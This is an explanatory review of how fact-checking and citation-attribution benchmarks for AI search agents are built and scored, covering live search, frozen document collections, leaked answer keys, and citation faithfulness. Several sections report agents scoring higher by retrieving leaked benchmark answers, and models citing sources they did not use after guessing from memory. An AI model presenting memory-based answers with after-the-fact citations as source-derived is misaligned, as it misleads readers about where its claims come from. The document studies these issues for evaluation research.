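Venktesh and colleagues mainly blame the verifier's weak grasp of numbers, such as ranges and thresholds. But the search improvement is probably smaller than it looks. They built the list of relevant evidence from web results for the same best-case queries, which favored those queries over other search methods. If searching with the claim found a different page with the right figure, that page could count as irrelevant because it wasn't on the list. SciFact-Open has the same problem with systems outside its pool.

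## Live search compared with frozen collections of web pages

A checker that searches the live web can get different results each time it runs, so its verdict can change even if the checker itself is unchanged. A frozen collection prevents this by giving the checker a fixed, stored set of documents to search instead of the web.

### What live search lets into a test

In *CommunityFact*, a benchmark of claims from social media, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) note that a live score can shift with the search provider's index, how it handles queries, the user's location and which pages block access. They treat the scores of models that search as estimates for one point in time, but don't measure how much the scores change. Commercial search engines also keep their ranking methods secret. If an agent scores lower on a second run, researchers may not be able to tell whether the agent or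 the search engine caused the drop.

Live search also returns evidence published after the claim. Someone who checked the Drug D claim in the week it appeared had only the trial report and the news story. A checker run three years later can also retrieve the review that found no effect, which can make the task easier or the answer key wrong. If annotators labelled the claim before the review came out, a checker that finds the review and answers "refuted" may lose a point.

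Live search can return pages that state the verdict on the claim being checked. Many benchmarks take their claims and labels from fact-checking websites, whose articles are still online. A checker that finds the right article can copy its conclusion without weighing any evidence.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argued in 2022, in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, that this problem is hard to avoid. Automated checkers refute a claim by finding a reliable text that contradicts it, but often no such text exists for new misinformation. If someone invents a story that a small hospital stopped using Drug D after twelve deaths, no newspaper will already have reported that this didn't happen. Professional fact-checkers instead trace the story to its origin and show that the source is fake or about something else. Their article is often the first direct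 counter-evidence.

Datasets of real false claims tend to have evidence that is either too weak to refute the claims or taken from the fact-checkers' own articles. Glockner and colleagues surveyed the datasets available at the time and found none that avoided both problems. They also showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on the fact-checkers' articles, which wouldn't exist for a new claim.

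The argument applies best to invented events. It is weaker for misreported findings like the Drug D claim, because the trial report was available from the start and shows what the claim left out.

### When the search finds the answer key

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured leaks of this kind in six medical question-answering benchmarks. They distinguish three kinds:

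| Leak | What the search returns | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Links to places that host test questions, such as dataset repositories and exam sites | Matching the links against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer | Finding the longest stretch of text shared with the question and dividing it by the question's length |
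| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Asking a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page gives away the answer |

On one dataset, the explicit-answer detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it reported.

Most of the tests used an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches are fully visible. Leaks of metadata alone had no consistent effect on its accuracy, but leaks of explicit answers had a large effect. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, the agent's working answer was right in 8% of cases just before such a leak and in 90% just after it.

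Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. The highest figure is for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agent got 24.8% of all 149 questions right and 20.8% of the 77 that had no leak of any kind, which is probably where the 4% comes from. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions. Without those three, its score would be 23.3%, so exposed answers account for about 1.5 points. The rest of the gap may be because the questions with metadata leaks were easier.

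Explicit leaks were far more common on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Excluding those questions would lower its accuracy from 87% to about 85%.

A high leak rate doesn't always inflate the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Restricting the search to trusted sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. An agent from the company Valyu had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

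All of these tests involved answering questions, so the 4% is not direct evidence about claim checking. In claim checking, the equivalent of an explicit answer is a fact-check article that repeats the claim and gives a verdict. A page that only repeats the claim, such as the original post, corresponds to a question-context leak, and a copy of the benchmark's claims on a dataset site corresponds to a metadata leak. However, a good fact-check is useful to a person who wants to know whether a claim is true, so it is a leak only if the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a system checks claims that nobody has checked before.

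### Searching to confirm what the model already knows

An agent can also reach the right answer without needing to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on BrowseComp, whose questions have short answers meant to be hard to find. Each model had four attempts at a question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. With no tools, the best model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of the questions.

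The researchers then let the agents search a frozen collection from which they had removed every document that supports the answer. Scores fell below what the same models achieved from memory:

| Model | From memory | Searching without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

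In a separate test with the evidence available, Fan and colleagues found that more than half of the agents' search queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in retrieved material. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents often guess an answer and then search for confirmation.

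The query histories support that conclusion better than the fall in scores does, because this scoring method counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Refusing may be the better behaviour when a system that is supposed to cite its sources can't find one.

Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions for LiveBrowseComp to make memory less useful. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark, such as a minor sports result or a software vulnerability. Every model solved fewer than 2% of the questions from memory, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort to answer either set, so the new questions are probably not harder to research. The questions will become less useful as developers train models on later data.

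A claim checker can take the same shortcut. It may label the Drug D claim false from memory, then search for a page that supports that label. The citation is still good if the page refutes the claim, but the same checker may do much worse on a claim about last week's trial.

### Choosing different sources from people

Models also tend to consult different websites than human checkers do. Singh and colleagues built *CommunityFact* from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. A note becomes public only after raters with differing views find it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned posts and notes from 2025 into 15,992 separate claims in five languages, labelled true or false according to the note. In an audit, the labels agreed with independent judgments for 90.3% of the claims checked.

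Singh and colleagues compared the websites that three searching models cited with those that the note writers had cited. They then gave the models the links from the notes and let them search again:

| Model | Overlap with notes, own search | Overlap with notes, links supplied | Macro-F1, own search | Change with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 83.8 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.02 | 78.1 | −0.7 |
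| GPT-5 nano | 0.13 | 0.56 | 75.6 | +1.5 |

The two models that moved towards the volunteers' sources improved. Gemini did not move towards them and did not improve, but its small drop was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that human-chosen sources lead to better verdicts.

That may be right, but the test is partly circular because the labels come from the notes. A model that reads the pages a note cites should agree with its label more often, even where the note is wrong. Different sources aren't necessarily worse, since Gemini had the lowest overlap but beat GPT-5 nano. Overlap also depends on how many pages a model cites, and Grok cited about 22 per claim while GPT-5 nano cited only one. Many of Gemini's recorded sources were Google search pages, which may hide the websites it relied on.

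Someone has to choose which pages go into a frozen collection. A collection built from the volunteers' links would suit Grok much better than Gemini, regardless of how well each model judges evidence.

### How AVeriTeC stores the web

AVeriTeC's claims come from professional fact-checkers, so both later evidence and leaked verdicts are a risk. Its annotators broke each check into questions and answers, using evidence that was online before the claim. For a competition in 2024, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, added 1,215 newer test claims and released a separate store of documents for every claim, partly because a paid search engine was too expensive for many teams. They built each store in four steps:

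1. ChatGPT writes search queries based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers.
2. It also writes distractor queries by changing names, dates or events in the claim, which bring in plausible but irrelevant pages.
3. A program sends the queries to Google, restricted to pages from before the claim, and saves every result on the first page.
4. The program adds the annotators' own sources, removes duplicates and shuffles the documents.

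The average store has 955 documents of about 6,100 tokens each. Finding the right one isn't trivial for a search program, but it is still easier than searching the live web. Suppose an annotator checking the Drug D claim asked, "Did admissions also fall among patients under 65?" The store will contain results for that question, whereas a checker on the live web would have to think of the question to find those pages.

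Despite the date limit, the stores contained human-written fact-checks of some claims in the newer part of the test set. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later released a cleaned version.

These articles may have raised scores in the competition. Twelve of the teams that described their systems used the stores, and their average score rose from 0.34 on the older test claims to 0.39 on the newer ones. Three teams used Google instead and averaged 0.36 on both sets of claims. Three systems are too few to prove much, and the teams using Google could also have found fact-checks.

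The stores also had gaps. One team found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the program had failed to properly extract the text of at least one gold document. Another team extended the extraction to PDFs and YouTube transcripts and got better results. A collection can therefore include a link to the right page but lack the page's evidence.

### Scoring evidence by its wording

In the 2024 competition, a claim counted as correctly checked only if the verdict was right and the evidence was good enough. Systems submitted their evidence as question-and-answer pairs, and a program compared these with the annotators' pairs. Let *Y* be the annotators' pairs, *Ŷ* the system's first ten pairs, and f(ŷ, y) the similarity of two pairs according to METEOR, a measure based on matching words. Then

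evidence score = (1 / number of pairs in Y) × the highest total of f(ŷ, y) over all ways of matching pairs in Ŷ with pairs in Y

Each pair can be matched only once, and the evidence passes if the score is at least 0.25. Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs about Drug D, and the system's best matches score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.11. The evidence score is 0.81/3, or 0.27, which passes. A system that submitted only the first pair would score 0.40/3, or 0.13, and fail.

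This rewards long lists of evidence. Adding two copies of every question raised the evidence score of the organisers' baseline by 2 points. METEOR also doesn't measure whether two similar sentences agree. In one case, the system's evidence contradicted the annotators' by giving different numbers, but it scored well because the wording was similar.

Members of the competing teams rated a sample of the evidence by hand, and the automatic score had almost no correlation with their ratings. The rank correlation was 0.005 for coverage of the annotators' evidence and 0.008 for relevance. The sample had only 278 items, and both methods ranked the teams in a similar order. Still, an individual pass or fail is a poor indication of whether a system found the evidence it needed.

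The 2025 competition replaced METEOR with Ev2R, a method that Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos had proposed in 2024. A language model acts as the judge and looks for the facts in the annotators' evidence, instead of their wording. The competition used the recall version, which measures how many of those facts the system's evidence also contains. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, reprint the final scores under both methods:

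| System | Old score (METEOR) | New score (Ev2R) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| yellow flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The baseline came first under the old scoring method and tied for last under the new one. Ullrich and Drchal, whose system won, say the change in scoring may partly explain their rise from third place the year before. They recommend further study of what earns a high score under the new method.

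Ev2R fixes the problem with wording, but it still compares everything with one set of human evidence, so a system that relies on other good sources can have low recall.

### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to agents that run many searches. It started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which came with answers but no sources. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched the web for pages supporting every clue. Human annotators then marked the supporting passages, checked that the pages together were enough to answer the question, and looked for more evidence when they weren't. This took 14 annotators over 400 hours and left 830 questions.

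The collection also needed hard negatives, which are pages that look relevant but don't help answer the question. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a program saved up to 100 Google results for each query. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 hard negatives per question.

With the collection fixed, researchers can change the search program and leave everything else alone. The table compares keyword search (BM25) with semantic search (Qwen3-Embedding-8B). Each cell gives the keyword result first:

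| Model | Accuracy | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 71.8% → 83.4% | 51.3% → 62.3% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 86.7% → 91.8% | 51.0% → 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 35.1% → 58.9% | 22.3% → 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 37.0% → 58.5% | 16.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 8.9% → 20.0% | 2.6% → 6.6% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from better search alone and needed slightly fewer searches. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

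Citation precision here is the share of an agent's citations that go to documents the annotators marked as evidence, and recall is the share of the marked documents that the agent cites. Unlike ALCE, which uses a verifier to read each sentence with its cited passages, this scoring doesn't check whether a document supports the sentence that cites it. An agent could therefore attach the right document to the wrong claim without losing points. As with SciFact-Open's pooled answer key, citing a good page that nobody marked counts as an error.

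The agents in these tests also saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result, so an agent could get credit for citing a document without having seen the supporting passage. The scores show whether an agent found and cited the expected documents, but they are weak evidence of attribution.

### From 100,000 documents to 553 million

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues tested a larger one by adding pages from a general web dataset, for a total of 9.8 million documents. (The paper calls this about ten times larger, but it is nearly 100 times.) Semantic search still beat keyword search, and they concluded that the original size was sufficient. But the advantage shrank, falling from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3 32B. They used only two weak agents in this test, and neither answered more than about 10% of the questions correctly on either collection.

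Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, looked for evidence for BrowseComp-Plus's questions in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that Nvidia had assembled for training language models. They added no documents to the collection. They kept a question only if agents and a human reviewer could find support for every clue, and they excluded any question if a single document revealed both the question and its answer.

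| | BrowseComp-Plus | First ClimbMix version, August 2026 | Second version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,195 | 553 million | 553 million |
| Questions | 830 | 57 | 80 |
| Relevant documents per question | 6 | 117 | 143 |

The October version belongs to a suite of 423 questions from four datasets. Only 37 of its 80 BrowseComp questions kept their original wording. In most of the others, the researchers reworded the question, narrowed it or removed a clue they couldn't confirm.

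GPT-5.4 did much worse on the larger of two document collections in *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), using the same search tools on both. It correctly answered 94.9% of 830 questions with 100,000 documents and 68.4% of 57 questions with 553 million. The questions differ, so collection size may not explain the whole gap. The second score also comes from a small sample, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 79%.

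Search tools that score almost the same on the smaller collection also differ more on the larger one. With an open agent model, Vuong and colleagues' tools beat a rival set by 0.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus and by 14 points on ClimbMix. The 14-point lead is a difference of only eight questions, so its size is uncertain.

Neither collection prevents a model from answering from memory. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 October questions correctly with search and 52.5% without it. With search, it retrieved evidence for an average of 75.5% of the facts needed for each question. Reporting only the 85.0% accuracy would not show that some answers had incomplete evidence. When given the evidence directly, the model correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed across the whole suite.

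### What a frozen collection costs

Building a collection around its questions ensures that the evidence is there, as far as the annotators can tell. An agent can then be sure that an answer exists, unlike a person searching the web. ClimbMix is more than 5,000 times larger than BrowseComp-Plus's collection but was assembled for another purpose, and researchers could fully confirm fewer than one in ten of BrowseComp-Plus's questions in it. That share understates what ClimbMix contains, since they used keyword search and required proof of every clue, including ones that weren't needed to identify the answer. The result still shows how unusual it is for a collection to hold complete evidence for a difficult question.

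The guarantee also changes which questions remain. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because their program failed to retrieve one or more of the supporting pages. Leaving out these questions avoids the blocked and missing pages that complicate checking live citations, but users will still ask questions like them.

Frozen collections also go out of date. A store of documents from before the later review on Drug D will always support the older verdict. That is appropriate when testing what a checker could have concluded from the evidence available on a given date, but not when testing whether it gives readers current information. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that some answers in the benchmarks they reused were already out of date. Updating the documents requires checking the answers again, and earlier scores are then no longer directly comparable with later ones.

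Missing sources are a bigger problem for measuring citations. BrowseComp-Plus marks about six evidence documents per question, whereas the researchers found well over 100 per question in ClimbMix, counting copies and pages that support only one clue. The live web is larger still, and a system trained to search it may normally cite a government database, a video or a post on X that the frozen collection lacks. The benchmark then measures how well the system works with a restricted set of sources, which provides little information about the citations its users would see.

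Researchers can't test many commercial assistants on a frozen collection of web pages, because outsiders can't replace the assistants' built-in search. They can instead run the live system once and save its queries, the pages it opened, and the date. Other people can then check the same citations against the same text, even after the pages change. Singh and colleagues say they will release such logs. The saved pages don't show what a different system would have found, so they don't make searches comparable across systems.

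## What each setting shows about attribution

A closed-evidence test shows whether a claim's source supports it. An open-domain test comes closer to showing whether the claim is true, because the checker can look beyond the cited page. A claim can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Suppose the later review is right and Drug D has no overall effect on hospital admissions. A model could then produce any of these four combinations:

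| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports it | "The trial reported a 12% fall in admissions among patients over 65", citing the trial report | "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%", citing the news story |
| The cited source does not support it | "The trial reported a 12% fall in admissions among patients over 65", citing a page that only describes the disease | "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%", citing the trial report |

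A checker that reads only the cited source should accept both claims in the top row, including the false one. A checker that ignores citations and always judges correctly whether a claim is true would accept both claims in the left column, including the one whose citation doesn't support it.

Checking whether a claim is supported and checking whether it is true can involve almost the same steps. In *Listen to the Context* (2025), which evaluates answers to questions about climate, mainly the evidence differs. To measure support, the verifier checks claims against the passages that the system retrieved before answering. To measure truth, a program searches the whole knowledge base again for each claim, and the verifier uses those results instead. This second check assumes the knowledge base is correct, so a claim that repeats an error in it can pass both checks.

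Researchers disagree about whether it matters more that a claim is true or that its source supports it. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct statement shouldn't count as a hallucination just because the retrieved passages don't contain it. That makes sense for a user who only wants the right answer, but anyone who wants to check the answer will find no evidence for it in those passages.

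### When the scores rank systems differently

The system with better citations can have more false claims. These invented counts show how:

| Per 100 claims | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 63 | 64 |
| Supported but false | 7 | 16 |
| Unsupported but true | 20 | 4 |
| Unsupported and false | 10 | 16 |
| **Support score** | **70** | **80** |
| **Truth score** | **83** | **68** |

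System B scores 10 points higher than System A on support but 15 points lower on truth. B might cite its sources accurately but choose unreliable websites, while A might remember many facts correctly but cite pages that don't contain them. The two systems have almost the same number of claims that are both supported and true, which neither score measures.

Let *s* be the share of claims with support, *a* the share of supported claims that are true, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

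truth score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

For System A, this is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.67, or about 0.83. For System B, it is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.68. Fadeeva and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the probability that a single claim is true.

A real open-domain checker wouldn't measure truth this accurately. There are pages that support seven of A's false claims and sixteen of B's. If the checker found those pages and accepted the claims, but made no other mistakes, A would score 90 and B would score 84, reducing A's lead from 15 points to 6.

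There seems to be no published case of two systems swapping places like this on the same set of answers. The nearest large comparison comes from the FACTS leaderboard, where Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on writing answers from a supplied document and on answering questions with a web search tool. Five of the models show how much the rankings differ:

| Model | With a supplied document | With web search |
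|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.9% (13th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 60.0% (15th) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% (3rd) | 77.7% (2nd) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10th) | 75.3% (3rd) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 74.8% (4th) |

Across all 15 models, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Many search scores are within a few points of each other, so some ranks are uncertain, but the changes for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far too large for that to explain.

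These results show that a good score with a supplied document does little to predict how well a model will answer with search. They don't show that ranking systems by support gives a different order from ranking them by truth, because the two tests use different questions and the search test scores answers rather than citations. A model that adds true facts from memory fails the document test, even though those facts could help it in the search test.

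A direct test would need labels for both support and truth on the same claims. Fadeeva and colleagues collected such labels for answers to 76 questions from several small models, but they used them to compare methods of detecting false claims, not to rank the models. Their work also shows why truth labels take a lot of work to produce. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims first. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were, so people reviewed all the claims in those two groups. On one model's claims, the review raised the labels' accuracy from 78% to 91%.

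### Good answers with incomplete citations

A low citation score can come from a bad answer or from a good answer that cites the wrong sources. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates these two problems.

Buchmann and Gurevych give an example in which a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports the answer, so better citations can't help. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure. If the model gives the right date but cites documents 3 and 4, the evidence is incomplete because document 2 is missing. They call this citation failure.

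Their benchmark, CiteControl, gives a model about 20 documents per question, with a known answer and a known set of documents that together support it. The main score leaves out response failures:

filtered recall = the average share of the required documents that the model cites, over the questions it answered correctly

Only a limited number of citations count for each question, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything. The score also doesn't depend on a verifier's judgment, because citations are matched to known documents.

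Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. When one document was enough to support the answer, every model with at least 3 billion parameters had a filtered recall above 95%. Scores were lower on MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of two to four facts from different documents:

| Model | Correct answers | Recall, all questions | Recall, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
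| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8% | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.4% | 62.5% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B missed about half of the required documents even when its answer was right. The models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out documents from earlier in the chain. In the Congo example, a model would cite the report of the coup but not the page that identifies Kinshasa as the capital.

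The table also implies that GPT-5.2 cited about 65% of the required documents on questions it got wrong. A benchmark that only checks citations against an answer key can therefore give substantial credit for wrong answers.

A verifier that reads only the cited documents would reject both the answer "1960" and the correct date when the evidence cited for that date is incomplete. An open-domain checker would probably accept the correct date, because it could search for the missing fact about Kinshasa. Running both checks on the same answer can therefore help separate citation failure from response failure. But a claim that fails both checks may still be true if the search missed the evidence.

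Deep research agents have similar trouble with multiple documents. Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent separately and found mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences from MS-Agent's summaries of single documents. The rate was 62.0% for Nvidia's AI-Q, which summarises together all the documents a query returns. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

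### Whether the model used the source

Fan and colleagues concluded that search agents often guess an answer and then look for a page that confirms it. The citation may support the claim perfectly even though the model didn't get the claim from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

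- The document is one of those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

Closed-evidence and open-domain benchmarks don't test whether a model got its claim from the source it cites, because they score only the finished text. Suppose two models both write "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and cite the same page, but one took the fact from the page and the other from its training data. A checker that sees only the outputs must give both the same score. To tell the models apart, researchers have to change what the models read and run them again.

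Wallat and colleagues did this with Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations:

1. The model answers a question using five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites two of them.
2. The researchers add the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of another document, such as a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
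3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words.

They added the words to three kinds of document and discarded the cases in which the model no longer produced the same words:

| Altered document | Usable cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
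| Cited for something else in the answer | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited. The paper describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the share of the model's normal citations that point to documents it didn't use may be very different. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original ones. It could have taken the answer from the original passages and then cited the Nixon one because the words matched.

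Most of the altered documents don't support the claim, so a good verifier would reject citations to them anyway. It is harder to detect when a cited page supports the claim but the model never used it, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

In a control test, the model was given only the altered document and still produced the same words in 14% to 21% of cases, although the researchers had expected almost none. Given the passages it had originally cited, it did so only about 30% to 40% of the time. The model's wording seems to change easily, which makes it difficult to tell which document affected an answer. The experiment also covers only one model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

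A more direct test would change the fact in the source. If researchers replaced 12% with 8% in the Drug D report, a model that relied on the report should write 8%. A model that still wrote 12% and cited the report would probably be answering from memory. Wallat and colleagues list such changes as a test of faithfulness but leave them for future work, because they think the test requires a better understanding of the model's internal processes.

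Researchers also disagree about whether a model should cite a document for a fact it learned in training. Wallat and colleagues think it should leave out the citation or name its own memory as the source. Buchmann and Gurevych expect models to cite the relevant documents even for these facts, because the citation is meant to help the reader verify the answer.

For a reader checking a single claim, Buchmann and Gurevych's position is more practical, since a supporting page is equally useful whether or not the model relied on it. Whether the model used the source matters more when information changes. If the trial report is corrected, a model that reads it can give the new result, while a model that relies on memory may repeat the old one and cite the corrected report. Memory is also unreliable for choosing sources. Saglain found that models answering without documents cited real papers unrelated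 to the claims.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A post-hoc citation can't have influenced the text because the text came first. It can still support the claim, and Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that adding citations afterwards often worked better. They compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all the methods:

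| Dataset | Expected citations included, while writing | Expected citations included, afterwards | Citation F1, while writing | Citation F1, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

On ALCE, citing after writing did much better on both measures than citing while writing. On REASONS, a dataset of scientific citations, the two approaches were almost equal. On FEVER, citing while writing had a better F1, but citing after writing produced many more of the citations in the answer key.

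The FEVER result is hard to interpret, however. If F1 used the share of expected citations as its recall, the 27% recall would limit F1 to about 43%, even with perfect precision. The F1 of 94% must therefore come from a different calculation, possibly one that counts only claims the model gave a citation for. In that case, a model could score 94% while leaving most claims without a citation.

Human evaluators also preferred the post-hoc answers, finding that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of them, compared with 69% of the answers written together with their citations. Saxena and colleagues call this "answer correctness", but it measures support, so an answer that accurately repeats a false source would pass.

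Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, the advanced post-hoc method searches repeatedly and verifies its citations. On FEVER, search raised the F1 of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. The results may also depend on model size, since in LAB small models often cited better after writing, while GPT-4 cited better while writing.

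An open-domain check is a weak test of a post-hoc citation, which a model finds after writing the claim, because the checker also starts with the finished claim and searches for a page about it. If a model writes that Drug D cut admissions by 12% and then finds a news story that reports it, a checker using a similar search may find the same story and confirm the claim without independent evidence.

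### Sentences or paragraphs

The length of the cited passage also affects the score. Suppose the Drug D report contains the sentence "Admissions fell by 12% in this group", and the previous sentence identifies the group as patients over 65. A citation to the admissions sentence alone doesn't fully support a claim about patients over 65, but a citation to the paragraph containing both sentences does.

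In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models and 585 questions about long documents. (A different team, also led by a Wang and a Zhang, wrote the study of leaked benchmark answers.) They divided each document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had the models cite the blocks. The models always saw the whole document, so only the block size changed.

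Models also cite more text when blocks are larger, so the researchers compared only statements with a similar total number of cited sentences. In 16 such comparisons, single sentences or the smallest usable blocks were never best, while blocks of four or eight sentences were best in 12.

For Llama 3.3 70B, on statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, citation F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with blocks of eight. Answer correctness changed much less. Across all statements, choosing the block size with the best citations changed it by −2.3% to +4.4%, depending on the model.

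Block size can change which model scores highest. On statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.536 with two-sentence blocks, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 0.398 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.393. With four-sentence blocks, both larger models scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the improvement comes from the way the score works. A block counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and only two of them support the claim:

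| | Eight separate sentences | One block of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The evidence is the same, but F1 more than doubles. Wang and colleagues respond that this problem doesn't affect recall because the verifier reads all the cited text together. They add that recall usually peaks before the largest block size. That peak shows that bigger blocks aren't always better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in F1 is real.

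The comparison also involves different statements. A statement that cites just one block of eight sentences falls into the group with 8 to 15 sentences, while a statement that cites single sentences needs at least eight citations to be in that group. Statements with that many citations are probably more complicated and harder to support, which would make single-sentence citation look worse than it is.

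Benchmarks often require sentence-level citations because these should be easier for people to check. The study didn't measure how long checking takes, but the researchers labeled 200 statements themselves and had the impression that they often needed to read the text around citations of one or two sentences. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. If a deep research agent links to whole web pages, its share of supported claims is therefore not directly comparable with a sentence-level score.

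### What a small research agent misses

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) separately measures whether the papers a research agent cites support its claims and whether the agent cites the papers it should. A single citation score would combine the two. The agent uses a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. It receives the title and abstract of a research paper as its question and writes a report with citations. The expected sources are the papers cited in the original paper, about 18 per question.

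All the expected papers are in a frozen collection of 1,062 documents, so a missing citation can't be due to a gap in the collection. Chaganti ran the agent on 63 questions, giving it either the expected papers or the papers its own search had found. The study also varied how many characters of each paper the model could read:

| Characters per paper | Supported claims, expected papers given | Supported claims, agent's own search | Expected papers cited, expected papers given | Expected papers cited, agent's own search |
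|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% | 62.5% | 40.3% |
| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 39.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 39.6% |

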